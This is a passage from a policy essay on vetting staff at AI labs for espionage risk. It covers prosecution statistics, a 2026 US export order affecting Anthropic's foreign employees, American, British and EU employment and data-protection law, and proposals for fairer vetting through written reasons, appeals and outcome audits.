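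The 80 per cent figure describes people whom prosecutors chose to charge. It doesn't measure what share of Chinese scientists are spies, and it would rise if investigators looked harder at Chinese suspects. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, used defendants' names to estimate their origin in cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. More Chinese spying, more attention to Chinese suspects, or both could explain the increase. The Justice Department also issued press releases about 83 per cent of the defendants with Chinese names but only 51 per cent of those with Western names, which would make the public think the imbalance was larger than it was.

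The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said its cases had rested on genuine security concerns, but conceded that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. By then the programme had frightened many people it never accused. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Still, a lab that treats its Chinese staff as suspects could lose people it needs, and those who stay may be slower to report an approach from Chinese officials.

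### Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026

In June 2026 a Commerce Department export order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's Mythos and Fable models. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter expressly covered Anthropic's employees. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of its security concern.

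Anthropic described the order as covering every "foreign national". American export rules normally exclude permanent residents from the term "foreign person", so a researcher with a green card could have lost access under the first term but kept it under the second. The difference soon had no practical effect because, as Fortune reported, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

The department withdrew the order after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security points out that the settlement covered only those models, and that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at all American labs from the most advanced models.

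Ordinary export licensing is slower but assesses each foreign employee individually. The application includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the employee will pass the technology on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. For information under the stricter arms-export rules, the policy is to refuse applications for Chinese citizens. Just Security suggests keeping those employees out of the few projects designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as some tests for biological or nuclear dangers, instead of cutting them off from advanced models altogether.

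### What American law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also restricts hiring methods that disproportionately exclude one of these groups, unless the employer shows they are related to the job and necessary for the business. A lab would break the first rule by refusing to hire anyone born in China, and could break the second by using an untested loyalty questionnaire that mostly failed people born there.

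Title VII's national-security exception applies only when an employer turns someone away for failing a security requirement that the government has imposed under a statute or presidential order. A defence contractor can therefore refuse a job to someone who can't get the necessary clearance. A lab's own vetting policy doesn't qualify. Advice from officials under the White House's voluntary vetting partnerships probably wouldn't either, because the partnerships are optional for labs.

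The federal government is retreating from the rules on adverse impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. It also argued that hiring methods are "presumptively job-related", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Former EEOC leaders replied that this conflicts with decades of Supreme Court decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths test.

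Labs shouldn't overestimate the effect of the DOJ opinion. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that people can still sue under it or under state law. California, where most of the big labs are based, has its own law against adverse impact.

A separate law, the Immigration and Nationality Act, bans discrimination by citizenship. It protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. An employer can treat these protected groups differently only where a law, regulation, presidential order or government contract requires it. Companies have faced discrimination claims after overestimating what export rules require. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks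 required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before starting work. A lab that advertised for "US citizens only" as a precaution would risk a similar claim. Visa holders can still use Title VII if a lab rejects them because of their national origin.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. It makes a narrow exception for investigations into a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer may then ask an employee to take a polygraph if that person had access to what was taken and is reasonably suspected of involvement, but can't dismiss them on the result alone. The ban also covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices, so an AI system that judged applicants' honesty from their voices might well be illegal. Federal law allows written integrity tests, although Massachusetts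 restricts them.

Other laws regulate background checks. The table gives the main duties of a lab in California.

| Check | Law | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Any report from an outside screening firm | Fair Credit Reporting Act (federal) | Get written consent. Before rejecting someone because of the report, give them a copy and time to dispute it |
| Outside firm's report on character or reputation | Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, or ICRAA (California) | Also explain the nature and scope of the inquiry, and let the person request a copy |
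| Credit history | Labor Code (California) | Check it only for listed kinds of job, which include many with access to trade secrets |
| Criminal record | Fair Chance Act (California) | Wait until after a conditional offer, weigh the offence against the job, and allow at least five business days for a reply |
| Medical or psychological questions | Americans with Disabilities Act (federal) | Ask nothing about disabilities before a conditional offer |

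In October 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal records, but California's rules still apply. The last row matters for Thiergart and colleagues' "Private SF-86" because the government's form asks about some psychological conditions, and a lab that asked every applicant those questions would probably break the law.

ICRAA conflicts most sharply with security. Tom Lyons, who works for an organisation that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that it can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates have a right to see the report and companies shouldn't show them a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security proposes that Congress override the relevant procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for all others. That would protect sources, but seeing the report also lets people discover that an investigator has confused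 them with someone of the same name. If Congress removes that right, it should provide another way to catch such mistakes.

### Britain and the European Union

British law is stricter than American law about nationality discrimination, but its national security exception is looser. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a British employer that refuses someone for being Chinese is discriminating directly, whatever visa they hold. But the Act also permits anything that is proportionate for safeguarding national security. Unlike the exception in Title VII, this doesn't depend on a government requirement, so Google DeepMind in London could try to rely on it for its own policy. It would have to persuade a tribunal that the policy was proportionate, and a blanket ban on a nationality would be hard to defend if checks on access would be enough.

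EU data-protection law lets employers handle criminal-record data only where national or EU law specifically allows it, and it limits decisions that a computer makes alone. A lab using a scoring formula would usually need a person with real power to change the outcome. The EU's AI Act bans most use of AI to infer emotions at work and classes AI that selects job applicants as high-risk. EU citizens working in another member state have strong protection against discrimination by nationality, while people from outside the EU have less.

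### Making vetting fairer

Fair vetting starts with criteria that fit the job. For each criterion, a lab should write down what kind of harm it is meant to prevent and why that harm is possible in this role. Heavy debts may be relevant for someone who can copy the weights, but not for someone who can only read the staff handbook. Written reasons would also make it easier to notice an unsupported criterion, such as homosexuality in 1953, for which nobody could cite a single case.

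People also need to know the reasons for a refusal and have a chance to answer them. In the US clearance system, an agency that plans to refuse someone sends a statement of reasons, and the person can reply and appeal. In the Navy's records, 5,825 people received such a statement over three years, and only 2,252 lost or failed to get a clearance in the same period. Some cases may have been unfinished, and others may have ended when the person left, but the figures suggest that replies matter and that many people kept or got a clearance after receiving a statement.

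A lab could copy the main steps cheaply, because only a few dozen people hold the most sensitive jobs and there would be few appeals to hear. It would give the employee its reasons in writing, allow a week or two for a reply and let somebody outside the security team decide the appeal. In the meantime, it could suspend the employee's access to the weights while keeping them on full pay. Applicants could at least see the facts behind the decision and correct any errors.

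Secret evidence makes this harder, since telling a real infiltrator what gave them away would help the next one. British employment tribunals sometimes hear such evidence without the employee present, while a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenges it on the employee's behalf. The advocate generally can't discuss the secret material with the employee, who may be the only person able to explain it. Even so, this is better than a recommendation that nobody outside the government can question.

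Labs should audit outcomes as well. RAND warns that assessors may favour people like themselves or notice only what confirms their first impression, and assessors are unlikely to spot either habit in their own work. An audit would compare how often the lab flags, delays and rejects people from different groups. The lab would have to collect demographic data separately and withhold them from the assessors. The records would also have to be accurate, unlike much of the clearance data that GAO checked.

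Outsiders may soon know less about the makeup of labs' workforces. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to stop requiring larger employers to report their staff by race and sex, though the proposal still needed final approval. Those reports never covered who failed a security check, so a lab would have needed its own figures for that anyway.

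Because the most sensitive teams are too small for the four-fifths test, several labs could pool their results through an outside auditor. A lab could also test its assessors, much as Oreopoulos tested employers, by giving them realistic files that are identical except for the person's name. If assessors refused "Wei Zhang" more often than "William Young", the lab would know that they weren't deciding cases by its written criteria.
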